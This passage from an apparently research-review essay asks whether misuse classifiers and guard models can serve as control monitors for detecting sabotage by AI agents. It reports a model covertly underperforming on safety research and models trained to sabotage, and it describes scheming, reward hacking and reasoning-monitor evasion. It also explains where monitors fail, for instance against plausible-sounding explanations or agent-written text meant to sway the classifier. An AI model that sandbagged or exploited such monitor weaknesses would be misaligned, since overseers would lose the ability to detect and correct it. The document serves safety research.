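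ObligationGuard's lead may be somewhat inflated because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its training data, drafted the test labels and judged whether the answers matched them. But people agreed with 95% of a sample of those judgements, and the guard also helped in a test that did not depend on them. When an agent first tried to finish a programming task, ObligationGuard gave it a list of what was missing. The share of 186 tasks that passed both functional and security tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, or to 12.4% when Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the list instead. Of the 39 programs that had worked but were insecure, 16 became secure, 20 stayed as they were and three stopped working.

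Duties were harder to find in longer and more complicated transcripts. Across five general models, recall was 43% when the earliest duty arose within four actions of the end, and 25% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end. When a transcript contained five duties, the models found fewer than a quarter of them and never listed all five.

### How far retraining closed the gap

Retraining fixed most of the problem for planted instructions but less of it elsewhere. ObligationGuard still misses over 40% of the duties, and AgentDoG 1.5 has better recall on ATBench but still raises many false alarms. Both started from general models, so the comparisons show that agent data helps, but not how much a chat guard would improve with the same training.

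The improvement can extend to risks outside the training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk, jailbreaks and planted instructions. On the other six, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 49.6% for the original model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. These results come from a single benchmark with one style of transcript, and Jiao and Anderson's classifiers lost much of their advantage on an entirely new collection.

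Most of these tests involve misuse, planted instructions or carelessness. The harmful aims in *AgentHazard* and AgentHarm come from users, and those in AgentDojo come from outside attackers. ObligationBench mostly collects cases where the agent overlooked something. StepGuard's training examples came from a pool in which about 63% of cases involve instructions planted in material that the agent reads. In such cases, the guard can look for the attacker's text in the transcript and check whether the agent obeyed it. If an agent decided on sabotage by itself, the transcript might contain no such text.

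## How detecting sabotage differs from detecting misuse

Sabotage is harder to label than most misuse, because the same flaw in an agent's code could be deliberate or accidental. It also involves a different adversary, takes more skill to recognise, has fewer real examples and is probably much rarer. Each difference makes guard models a weaker precedent for control monitors, but each of these objections has a reasonable reply.

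### Intention and outcome

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can tell sabotage from honest work. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated nine of them, three of them twice, aiming to reach a different main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors examined the records. They had 90 minutes for each, help from AI models and as much computing power as they wanted for rerunning experiments.

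The auditors' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged experiments and 40% for the honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. Sabotage was hard to identify partly because honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices. Surprising results are also weak evidence of sabotage. Before six of the experiments, researchers tried to predict the answers to the main questions, and only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct.

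Anthropic ran into the same problem when it trained some models to sabotage its work, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A grading model that checked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage also found such flaws in the work of models without this training. When it checked only for clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain, it found none in the benign models' work.

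OpenAI has reported a case with this ambiguity. In August 2026 its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was making oddly little progress on safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, presenting one task in each pair as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

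The cause of the shortfall is uncertain. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which Astra refused openly or wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help, the shortfall was still 4.7 percentage points. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it can't rule out motives that never appeared in the reasoning.

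Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish misalignment classifiers from control monitors. A misalignment classifier estimates whether an agent knowingly broke its developers' rules. A control monitor helps prevent a defined bad outcome, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server, by flagging the actions that lead to it.

A developer can test a control monitor objectively. A red team has an agent try to cause the bad outcome in a sealed environment, and the developer records whether the outcome occurred and whether the monitor flagged the attempt. Neither fact depends on what the agent wanted. A misalignment classifier judges the agent's intention, which can't be checked in a comparable way, so the developer has to rely on people's opinions of the transcript. People disagree most about ambiguous transcripts, and a red team searching for the classifier's mistakes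 will mostly find transcripts of that kind. It is then unclear whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of objective labels in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They gave agents ordinary tasks in working computer systems and secretly assigned some of them a harmful side task. If the side task was to disable a monitoring function, a script later ran the function to check whether it still worked. The team excluded the roughly 49% of attempts in which the agent failed at its side task, so the results do not cover unsuccessful sabotage.

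Outcomes are harder to check when the harm is a wrong conclusion or work left undone. Shenoy and colleagues had to use the honest version of each experiment as the standard, although honest experiments can also be wrong. OpenAI could measure Astra's shortfall only by comparing many attempts at matched tasks. Intention also matters because a developer can correct a mistake and carry on, but a deliberate act is a reason to distrust everything else the model has done.

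Misuse labels sometimes depend on intention too. For example, a fake login page might be part of an authorised test. Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons mostly avoid this difficulty by restricting content whatever the user's purpose. In much the same way, a control monitor can flag actions that lead to a well-defined bad outcome, whatever the model's intention.

### The watched model as the adversary

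The people who attacked Anthropic's misuse classifiers could send message after message and see which ones got through. An agent in a developer's own systems usually has less freedom to experiment. The developer controls what information the agent receives, records its actions and can revoke its permissions. The developer might withdraw the model after a single clear attempt at sabotage.

In other respects, the agent has an advantage over an outside attacker. It may be more capable than its monitor, and it already has access to the systems it could damage. It also writes much of the text that the monitor reads.

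*Terminal Wrench* (2026) illustrates how much a monitor can depend on an agent's written reasoning. The dataset contains 3,632 transcripts of agents exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. GPT-5.4, prompted as a monitor, separated these from legitimate work with an AUROC of 0.97 when it saw the agents' reasoning and 0.92 when it saw only their actions and the results. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 5%, where recall fell from 82% to 44%. Storf and colleagues gave their monitors only the actions and results, partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its decisions.

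OpenAI's tests suggest that models are getting better at evading monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Such tests measure ability and are weak evidence that any current model is trying to evade monitoring. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

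Developers of misuse classifiers know that their adversaries exist, whereas a developer preparing for sabotage has to assume an adversary and choose how capable and determined it is. If the assumed adversary is too weak, the test result is falsely reassuring, and if it is too strong, the developer may add safeguards that current models do not require.

### Competence at the task

Detecting sabotage can take more expertise than detecting misuse. A labeller doesn't usually need a chemistry degree to see that someone is asking how to make a weapon, but an auditor has to know how to design an experiment to judge whether one supports its conclusion. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, a researcher planted 33 flaws for auditors with varying levels of experience in machine learning and AI safety to find. Sixteen of the flaws were missed entirely by every auditor who had the chance to find them.

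The strongest models probably did better than the human auditors, even though only the humans could run experiments. On average, a human audit fully identified 17% of the planted flaws, compared with 26% for an audit by GPT-6 Astra and 32% for one by Claude Fable 5.1. These differences are uncertain, since the 95% intervals for both models' advantage include zero. Across nine models, the correlation between general ability and success at identifying flaws was 0.84. Nine models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that small monitors would do poorly at this task.

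A lot of misbehaviour is easier to see than a flaw in a research project. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six general models, several of them small or inexpensive versions, could tell which of 5,021 texts contained reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task). Without special training, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.962.

The four strongest models that completed the test were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources made up of long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other sources. Those two sources also differ from the rest in subject, length and how researchers labelled them, so it is unclear which feature caused the drop.

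Training can make up for some missing ability. ObligationGuard, with 8 billion parameters, found more neglected duties in coding transcripts than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Repeated checks also help. Shenoy and colleagues ran each model twice on every record, with different prompts. Fable 5.1's average score for identifying flaws, with half credit for partial answers, rose from 37% for a single audit to 45% when they counted the better of the two answers for each flaw. In practice, someone would have to recognise which answer was better. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified in any human or AI audit.

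A small monitor therefore seems better suited to checking visibly dangerous actions, such as deleting logs or changing permissions, than to checking research or design work. A developer may need a stronger model to monitor that work, and stronger models are also harder to trust.

### Sources of examples

Chatbot companies receive real misuse attempts every day, and bounty programmes have supplied many more. But developers who want examples of sabotage mostly have to use substitutes. The table compares the four main kinds of substitute.

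| Source | What is realistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward hacking | An agent cheated without instructions to do so | Cheating for a score differs from working against the developer, and researchers collect only the cases they notice |
| Provoked misbehaviour | The agent's own response to a situation | Researchers designed the situation to bring out bad behaviour |
| Constructed transcripts | Often the task, and sometimes the computer system | A model followed instructions to misbehave, or another model invented the events |
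| Models trained to sabotage | The model misbehaves in new situations without instructions | The training may produce cruder or more frequent sabotage than a real saboteur would attempt |

Public collections of reward hacking are large, but only part of the material resembles an agent at work. Quan and colleagues combined eleven datasets into 92,761 entries, of which 66,760 are multiple-choice questions. They recorded whether each behaviour arose without instructions or researchers deliberately elicited it. They also trained detectors on five of six sources at a time and tested them on the sixth. Training improved the average AUROC on five of the six held-out sources, so what a detector learns from one kind of reward hacking often applies to another.

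Natural examples can be scarce even for reward hacking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a test set with 41 transcripts of natural hacks and 128 transcripts with hacks inserted by its developers. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the natural hacks covered only a few types. The median transcript has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one command that counts as a hack. A guard model that checks a chat message has far less harmless material to search through.

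OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, built simulated situations to provoke misbehaviour. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* uses covert actions as a stand-in for it, defining them as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". The two organisations found such actions in several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Provocation does not always work. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Kirk and colleagues that found no cases of models sabotaging safety research without instructions to do so.

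Constructed transcripts are the easiest to produce in quantity. Storf and colleagues made 2,000 of them by adapting Anthropic's constitutional method, using a single definition of scheming as the constitution. In one pipeline, a model wrote a whole transcript at once, another model rated its realism, and the first model then revised it. In the other, one model played an agent with a harmful goal while a second made up its tools' responses. Half of the transcripts from each pipeline were harmless.

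Storf and colleagues also had to remove badly labelled examples. A filter given only the same information as the monitor would probably miss the same cases and remove them from the data. The team therefore included the expected harmful strategy in the filter's input, so the filter only had to confirm that the transcript contained it.

The researchers used the constructed data to choose prompts for general models, then tested the resulting monitors on 7,500 transcripts from working computer systems. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. The monitors chosen with the two kinds of constructed data scored 0.853 and 0.866. The constructed data therefore helped develop monitors that worked in more realistic settings, although the agents in those settings were also following secret instructions.

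Fifteen candidate prompts were enough to find a good monitor, and more elaborate prompt rewriting usually gave no improvement or made the results worse. The team also fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on all 2,000 transcripts. Choosing the best of the fifteen prompts had raised the model's score by 0.19, and fine-tuning did not significantly improve on that. The pilot used only one model and one training set-up, but it is direct evidence that training on constructed sabotage may add little to a capable general model with a good prompt.

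Low-quality data may not be the whole explanation. Storf and colleagues also optimised a monitor's prompt on 1,000 transcripts from the realistic settings, and that monitor scored 0.81, no better than the ones they developed on invented transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues went further and trained models to be saboteurs. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed the instruction and the private reasoning from the resulting transcripts, and fine-tuned three models on what remained. The models then sabotaged tasks they had not seen in training. A developer can use such models to generate as many transcripts as it likes, but it still has to work out which ones contain sabotage, because a saboteur also does a lot of normal work. The team did not train these models to hide their sabotage, so catching them is little evidence that a monitor would catch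 a careful saboteur.

Shenoy and colleagues' human saboteur is probably the most realistic substitute for a skilled AI saboteur, but that one researcher produced only twelve sabotaged experiments. Most developers could sensibly use constructed transcripts for development, working systems with automatic checks for testing, and the few natural cases as a final check.

Natural cases of sabotage may become less scarce. IT之家 reports that OpenAI searched records of its employees' coding sessions with Astra. In 0.25% of tasks related to safety and alignment and 0.11% of ordinary capability research tasks, Astra decided in its reasoning to help less without telling the user.

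### Rarity and false alarms

Consider a hypothetical developer whose agents produce a million transcripts, of which ten contain sabotage. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be good by the standards of most published tests. It flags

0.80 × 10 = 8 real cases and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

Of the 1,008 flags, 8 are real, so the precision is about 0.8%. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%.

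The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, which nobody knows. If the harmful case were as common as Astra's covert withholding of help in safety research, at 0.25%, the same monitor would flag 2,000 real cases and just under 1,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 67%. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if 1% of projects contained sabotage, their human auditors' error rates would mean that only 1.6% of flagged projects were real cases, compared with 1% of projects picked at random.

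Reading the flagged transcripts lets a developer measure the monitor's precision but not its recall. In the example, reviewers would find eight real cases among the 1,008 flags. They would find the same eight whether the million transcripts contained 10 cases of sabotage or 300, because the missed cases are all in transcripts that nobody read.

Reading a random sample of that pile does not help much. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing. The highest rate of missed sabotage, p, that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

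(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03%.

The monitor may have missed up to about 300 cases in the million transcripts, so its recall could be anywhere from under 3% to 100%. Developers therefore estimate recall by running the monitor on staged cases they know are harmful. The less these cases resemble real sabotage, the less reliable the estimate is.

A lack of flags from a monitor is weak evidence that a model is not covertly underperforming, as Astra's behaviour on safety research shows. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the affected sessions as misalignment, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed the problem because their work had stalled. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. Transformer reported that OpenAI had already said in Astra's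 system card that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Wrongly refusing an answer harms the customer immediately, and nobody may ever review the case. A false alarm about a finished transcript only wastes a reviewer's time, but if the monitor blocks actions, a false alarm can do about as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

Reviewing the flags can still take a long time. If each of the 1,008 flags took 90 minutes to review, the time the audits of research projects took, the reviewers would need about 1,500 hours. Many flags would take much less time, since a person can often see at once that a user asked for the action. In subtle cases, even 90 minutes might not be enough for a reviewer to decide.

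Rarity is less of a handicap for control in one respect. Catching one person who misuses a chatbot reveals little about other users, but catching one clear act of sabotage reveals something about every copy of the model. The developer may not need to catch all ten cases. With a recall of only 20%, and if each case is detected independently, the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

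Assuming independence is optimistic, because a monitor that can't recognise one kind of sabotage may miss all ten cases for the same reason. A reviewer also has to recognise a flagged case as sabotage.

Treutlein and colleagues found that people were good at detecting sabotage when it was overt. An automated auditing program tested three sabotaging models and two benign ones. Its summaries and average scores singled out only one of the sabotaging models, because clear evidence in individual transcripts was lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. For rare harms, a developer should therefore examine the most suspicious cases individually instead of looking at averages.

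### The shared machinery

Much of what developers learned from misuse classifiers also applies to detecting sabotage. A control monitor also needs a score, a threshold, a log of its inputs and a way to send flagged cases to a person. The same formula gives the cost of a cascade. A developer who has run a misuse classifier on live traffic will already have dealt with private data in transcripts, reviewers who disagree and thresholds that need adjusting after each new model.

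Monitors can be worth running before they are good enough to rely on. A developer can use a misalignment classifier to flag the most suspicious 0.1% of transcripts and learn how its agents misbehave in ordinary work, which staged tests cannot show. The threshold is easy to set on live traffic, whatever the true base rate of misbehaviour, because it depends only on how many transcripts reviewers can read. The developer can then use confirmed cases to make staged examples more realistic. These cases will be biased towards the kinds of misbehaviour that the classifier already detects, so the developer also needs other sources, such as complaints from people who work with the agents.

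OpenAI says it is deploying misalignment monitoring broadly, and it has also used such monitoring to compare models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was quietly doing less work on safety research, mostly without being flagged. The comparison is therefore useful only for the kinds of misbehaviour the monitors could detect. OpenAI is now developing evaluations and monitors for covert underperformance, which it can base on real cases.

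## Whether training on misuse carries over to monitoring agents

Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a developer could adapt constitutional classifiers to misaligned models by rewriting the constitution. They mentioned this in one clause of their paper and did not test it. A classifier trained on misuse may already have learned something useful for monitoring agents. Using that classifier would take less work than adapting one and would need no examples of sabotage.

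*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) goes in the other direction, adapting a monitor from control research to detect misuse. The monitor is based on the finding that monitors often do better when they see less of the transcript. Martin and Roger's paper from May 2026 is the most direct test of whether training on misuse helps with monitoring agents.

### Training on a single token

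Martin and Roger trained three general models from the Qwen3 family, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each training example paired a prompt, which contained a rule and a text to classify, with the correct answer, 1 or 0. The models learned only from the answer token, and the examples included no explanation of why an answer was right.

| Dataset | Size | What the model had to detect | Use |
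|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical harm | 50,000 conversations | A user seeking help with chemical weapons | Training |
| Cyber harm | 50,000 conversations | A user seeking help with hacking, fraud or stalking | Training |
| ControlArena | 4,000 agent transcripts | A harmful side task that nobody requested | Training and testing |
| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | A positive opinion of the film | Training, as an unrelated control |
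| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 reasoning traces | Hidden work on a maths problem | Testing |

The chemical conversations came from the same constitution that Sharma's team had used. For cyber harm, Martin and Roger wrote a new one. A helpful-only model invented 10 kinds of user and 200 scenarios, then wrote up to 15 conversations for each combination, in a harmful and a harmless version:

10 × 200 × 2 × 15 = 60,000 possible conversations.

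The model produced 53,333 training examples, and a check by Claude Opus 4.5 removed about 13% of them. The model was instructed to avoid grey areas, so the examples were fairly clear-cut, but sabotage is often harder to classify.

The agent transcripts came from Storf and colleagues' collection. In one training setting, the agent uses tools such as online banking, and in the other it edits the code that runs a language model and may secretly disable the logging. Even the models trained on these transcripts were tested in two settings they had not seen. One was command-line work, where the side task might be to download and run a malicious script, and the other was cloud administration, where it might be to add a hidden administrator account.

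The reasoning traces came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In each trace a model answers a biology question, and in some it also covertly tries to solve a maths problem. Martin and Roger removed the traces in which Opus 4.5 could not find the maths even when told what both tasks were. This was reasonable, since a trace that never mentions the maths contains nothing to detect, but it also removed the best-hidden cases.

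### How much carried over

Training on cyber harm alone produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. The calculation is

share recovered = (AUC after cyber training − AUC before) / (AUC after transcript training − AUC before).

For example, if training on agent transcripts raised a model's score from 0.80 to 0.92, a 75% share of that gain would put the cyber-trained model at 0.89. That model would have seen no agent transcripts in its classification training. Training on cyber harm carried over better than training on chemical harm or film reviews.

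Part of the reason may be that the sabotage in the test resembled hacking. A model that has learned to recognise malware and unauthorised access in chat is better prepared to notice an agent downloading malware or adding a hidden account. The result is weaker evidence about sabotage through bad experimental design or lack of effort. The cyber set also had more than ten times as many examples as the transcript training set, which had about 3,000. Each conversation was therefore much less useful for training than a transcript, although conversations are far cheaper to generate.

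A developer who has some agent transcripts can train on both those and misuse conversations. Martin and Roger trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed number of transcripts and increasing numbers of cyber conversations. Its scores on agent transcripts and covert reasoning were still rising at 14 conversations per transcript. Each training example came with the prompt for its own task, which probably helped keep the model from becoming just a cyber classifier.

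Resistance to planted instructions carried over too. The team added text to the user's message in some cyber conversations to persuade the classifier not to flag them. They then put similar text in the agent's messages in the transcripts, where a saboteur could write it. The untrained model was very vulnerable to this text, and the trained one was much less so. This is encouraging because gpt-oss-safeguard had become worse at resisting such instructions after its policy training.

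The effect depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. At a well-chosen rate, training on ordinary cyber conversations produced almost as much resistance as training on those with planted instructions. Including the planted instructions mainly made the choice of rate matter less. The test used the same style of attack as the training, so an agent that invented a different style might succeed more often.

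The improvement did not depend on the prompt's exact wording. The trained model performed just as well when the prompt was paraphrased or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0.

### The gain from film reviews

Training a model on film reviews made it surprisingly good at detecting covert reasoning, even though the reviews were unrelated to hidden maths. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the starting model's extremely poor calibration on the covert reasoning dataset.

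Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation. If the untrained model scored every trace far too low, raising all the scores by the same amount would fix much of the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Training on the film reviews must have improved the order as well. The model may have needed practice at expressing a judgement in one token. Before training, small differences in its probability of answering 1 might have reflected irrelevant features, such as the length of the text, and any classification task could have helped to correct this.

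Some of the benefit of cyber training may have the same mundane cause. But on agent transcripts, cyber training helped more than training on film reviews, so the subject of the training data mattered. Cyber training also helped when the model could reason at length instead of giving its judgement in one token.

### Ignoring the prompt

A model trained on a single task can learn the rule from its examples and stop using the prompt. Martin and Roger found two forms of this, which they call overflowing and sticking.

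Overflowing means applying a rule too broadly. After training on cyber harm, a model began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though it was prompted to flag only cyber attacks. Every harmful conversation in its training data involved cyber harm, so the rule "flag anything harmful" fit the labels as well as the actual rule did. A monitor with this fault might flag any change to a security setting when its developer asked it to flag only tampering with logs.

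Sticking means continuing the old task after the prompt has changed. The team gave a trained model conversations like those in its training and asked whether the user was French. The model still answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. It did not stick on agent transcripts, which look different enough from the cyber conversations. A monitor could stick if a company trains it on the company's own transcripts under one policy and then uses it on the same kind of transcript under another.

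Both failures make sense if the prompt never varies in training, because a model can then get every label right without using the prompt. Meta had tried to prevent a similar problem in Llama Guard by removing categories from some training prompts.

Martin and Roger followed the classification training with general instruction training, in which the model learns to answer many kinds of requests. This largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

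The order of training matters because a classification example contributes one token and an instruction example contributes about 4,000. The team used 3,000 agent transcripts and 200,000 instruction examples, so the classification tokens made up

3,000 / (3,000 + 200,000 × 4,000) ≈ 0.0004%

of the total. Training averages the error over all the tokens in a batch, so shuffling the two sets together drowned out the classification examples. When the models did all the classification training first, they kept most of the benefit through the instruction stage, at all three sizes. Giving each classification token 125 times its normal weight also helped.

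The team had each Qwen3 model write its own answers to the instruction examples, so that the instruction stage would not also teach the model a new style. Training on another model's answers, as developers might do in practice, could erase more of what the model had learned earlier.

These results weaken the contrast between special training and general ability. A developer may not need a separate guard model, and could instead add classification examples to the training of a general model that also acts as a monitor. This seems to do little harm to the model's general abilities. After training on 42,000 cyber conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as before on tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

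### Better reasoning from one-token training

Qwen3 models can also reason in writing before they give a verdict, in this case a score from 0 to 100. Martin and Roger trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one-token answers about cyber harm, then let it reason about agent transcripts. Its AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.94, which means the share of pairs in which it ranked a harmless transcript above a harmful one fell from 16% to 6%. This was unexpected because the training contained no reasoning.

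To see what changed, the team ran the model eight times on each transcript. Before classification training, it detected the side task in only some runs. Afterwards, it detected the task in nearly all of them and was more likely to give a high score when it did. It also gave harmless transcripts slightly higher scores, though these stayed well below 50.

Some monitoring systems have one model summarise a transcript for another to judge. Models trained on agent transcripts mentioned the side task more often in their summaries. Models trained on cyber harm mentioned it no more often than before, but were more likely to describe it as suspicious. Misuse training therefore seems to have taught the models to treat dangerous actions as suspicious more than to find them.

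One-token training did about as well as reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning its way to a correct verdict. One-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The team had not tuned the reinforcement learning much, so the comparison is not strong. On gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons before it answers, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent, so the large gain may be partly specific to Qwen3.

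### Learning from its own labels

Reasoning made the models better classifiers, and one-token training made them better at reasoning. Martin and Roger combined the two to train a model without any correct labels:

1. The model reasons about each text in the training set and labels it.
2. The model trains on those labels as one-token answers.
3. The improved model labels the texts again, and the cycle repeats.

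After five rounds, the model came close to one trained on the true labels. In each round, the quick answer gains some of the accuracy of slow reasoning, and the better quick answer then improves the next round's reasoning. Occasional mistakes in the labels do limited damage because they don't all bias the model the same way, but training reinforces consistent mistakes. For example, if the model always accepts a harmful change that the agent describes as an improvement, its labels will teach it to keep doing so.

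The method also needs a set of transcripts in which sabotage is reasonably common. Suppose a developer tried it on 100,000 real transcripts, of which ten contained sabotage, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The training set would contain at most ten correct examples of sabotage and about 1,000 harmless transcripts mislabeled as sabotage.

### What the test leaves open

The agents in the transcripts were following secret instructions to misbehave, and staged sabotage may be cruder than real sabotage. The question in the monitor's prompt is about deliberate sabotage, but the labels depend on whether the agent carried out its assigned side task. The experiment therefore tests control monitoring, not judging intention, which *Misalignment classifiers* treats as a separate job.

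The agents also did not adapt to the monitor. A red team could have told an agent how the monitor worked, or let it try again after each detection, as participants in Anthropic's bounty programme could. The planted instructions were a step in this direction, but the team chose them in advance.

The scores on agent transcripts are also plain AUCs, not the stricter logAUC that the team used for covert reasoning. The team had only 4,000 agent transcripts and used about 3,000 for training, so it could hardly have measured very low false positive rates. If half of the remaining 1,000 were harmless, a single false alarm would mean a false positive rate of 0.2%.

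### Training on generated sabotage

Storf and colleagues came closer to what Sharma's team had suggested by generating their transcripts from a written definition of scheming. They used the transcripts mainly to choose prompts. They tried fine-tuning once, on the large open model Kimi K2.6, and it gave no significant improvement over a well-chosen prompt.

The team used an open model because the companies that offer fine-tuning of leading closed models rejected the scheming transcripts in their content checks. Outside researchers may therefore find it hard to train the strongest models as monitors, even if the training would help. The team also used one training configuration without searching thoroughly for better settings, and warns that more extensive training might do better.

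Differences between the studies may explain why Martin and Roger found much larger gains on transcripts from the same collection. Their models were mostly smaller, which left more room for improvement, and their in-domain training used transcripts from working computer systems, not invented ones. They also compared the trained models with the untrained versions under one fixed prompt for each task. Choosing a better prompt had already produced a large gain for Kimi, so training would have looked very effective if Storf and colleagues had compared their fine-tuned model only with the basic prompt. A better prompt might have provided some of the gain in the Qwen3 experiments too.

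Automatically rewriting the prompts did not help, possibly because the software could optimise only for correct verdicts at a cutoff score of 5 out of 10, while the team measured how well the monitor ranked transcripts at low false positive rates. Refining the prompts by hand significantly improved results with one of the two sets of generated transcripts. In most other cases, further optimisation fitted the prompts to quirks of the generated data.

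The successful monitors often relied on needlessly complicated code, differences between what an agent did and what it told the user, and comments that revealed the agent's intent, such as a remark that a change should be subtle. A careful saboteur would leave out such comments. The monitors tended to miss cases where the agent openly reported a suspicious action but made it sound harmless or gave a plausible technical reason for it. Catching these requires judging whether an explanation is believable, which a monitor probably learns little about from clear-cut conversations about hacking.

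*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, a 2025 post, describes an earlier test of whether a monitor chosen for one kind of misbehaviour could detect another. The project searched over prompts and models using transcripts of sabotage. The best monitor, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 99.3% on those transcripts and 93.9% on reward hacking in programming tasks. It still did well on reward hacking, but it wrongly ranked pairs of good and bad transcripts almost nine times as often. Both figures may be too high, because language models helped to correct the labels and would tend to miss the same cases as the monitor.

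### When training makes a monitor worse

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, found that training on one kind of misbehaviour can make a monitor worse at detecting others. Their test set has 3,010 examples in matched pairs, with one good and one bad response to each task. The bad responses include unsafe answers, insecure code, answers that give in to a misleading hint, and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose).

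Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on insecure code reduced the share of insecure programs it missed from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. But the same fine-tuned model missed 86% of the specification gaming in programming tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3 instead on answers that gave in to hints produced a model that missed very little misbehavior of any kind but wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless responses.

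Even after training on all 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of the specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. Part of this increase may come from a higher threshold for flagging, since the full training also reduced false alarms overall. Yang and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so we can't tell from their results whether the model became more reluctant to flag responses or worse at telling good ones from bad.

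The failure resembles sticking, because the model seems to have learned what misbehaviour looks like from its examples and overlooked anything else. Instruction training after the classification stage might have helped, but the team did not try it. The similarity between the tasks probably matters too, since a user asking for malware has much more in common with an agent installing it than insecure code has with a fabricated citation. A developer who trains a monitor on misuse should therefore test it on kinds of sabotage that look nothing like the training data, because an average over familiar kinds could hide a loss in performance on unfamiliar ones.

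### Small trained monitors against large prompted ones

On some tasks, such as ObligationGuard's search for neglected duties, training has been enough for a small model to match a much larger one. It is unclear whether this also holds for detecting sabotage, because the main studies used different measures.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an AUC of 0.94 on agent transcripts after cyber training, with reasoning. The best prompts that Storf and colleagues found for leading models scored about 0.86, but on their narrower measure, which stops at a false positive rate of 20%. It is possible to work out what an AUC of 0.94 implies on that measure. The part of the ROC curve above 20% can contribute at most 0.80 to the area, so the part below must contribute at least 0.14. Dividing by the width of 0.20 gives the lowest possible score:

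(0.94 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.70.

The highest possible score is 0.94, because recall never falls as the false positive rate rises, so its average over the first fifth of the curve can't exceed its average over the whole curve. The small model's score would lie between 0.70 and 0.94, so it could be well behind the large prompted models or well ahead of them. The test sets also differ, since one covers two settings and the other covers five.

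The results from Yang and colleagues are less favourable to small models. Prompted GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far less misbehaviour than most of the open models, and after fine-tuning, the small Qwen3 model missed most of the specification gaming. The two general models were also inexpensive, so a developer who trusted one of them would have had little reason to train the smaller model for that job.

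A fair comparison would give a trained small model and a well-prompted large one the same transcripts and measure each model's recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. It would need many more harmless transcripts than sabotaged ones. Even the collection of 7,500 transcripts that Storf and colleagues built has only about 3,750 harmless ones, so measuring a rate of 0.1% would depend on about four wrongly flagged transcripts.
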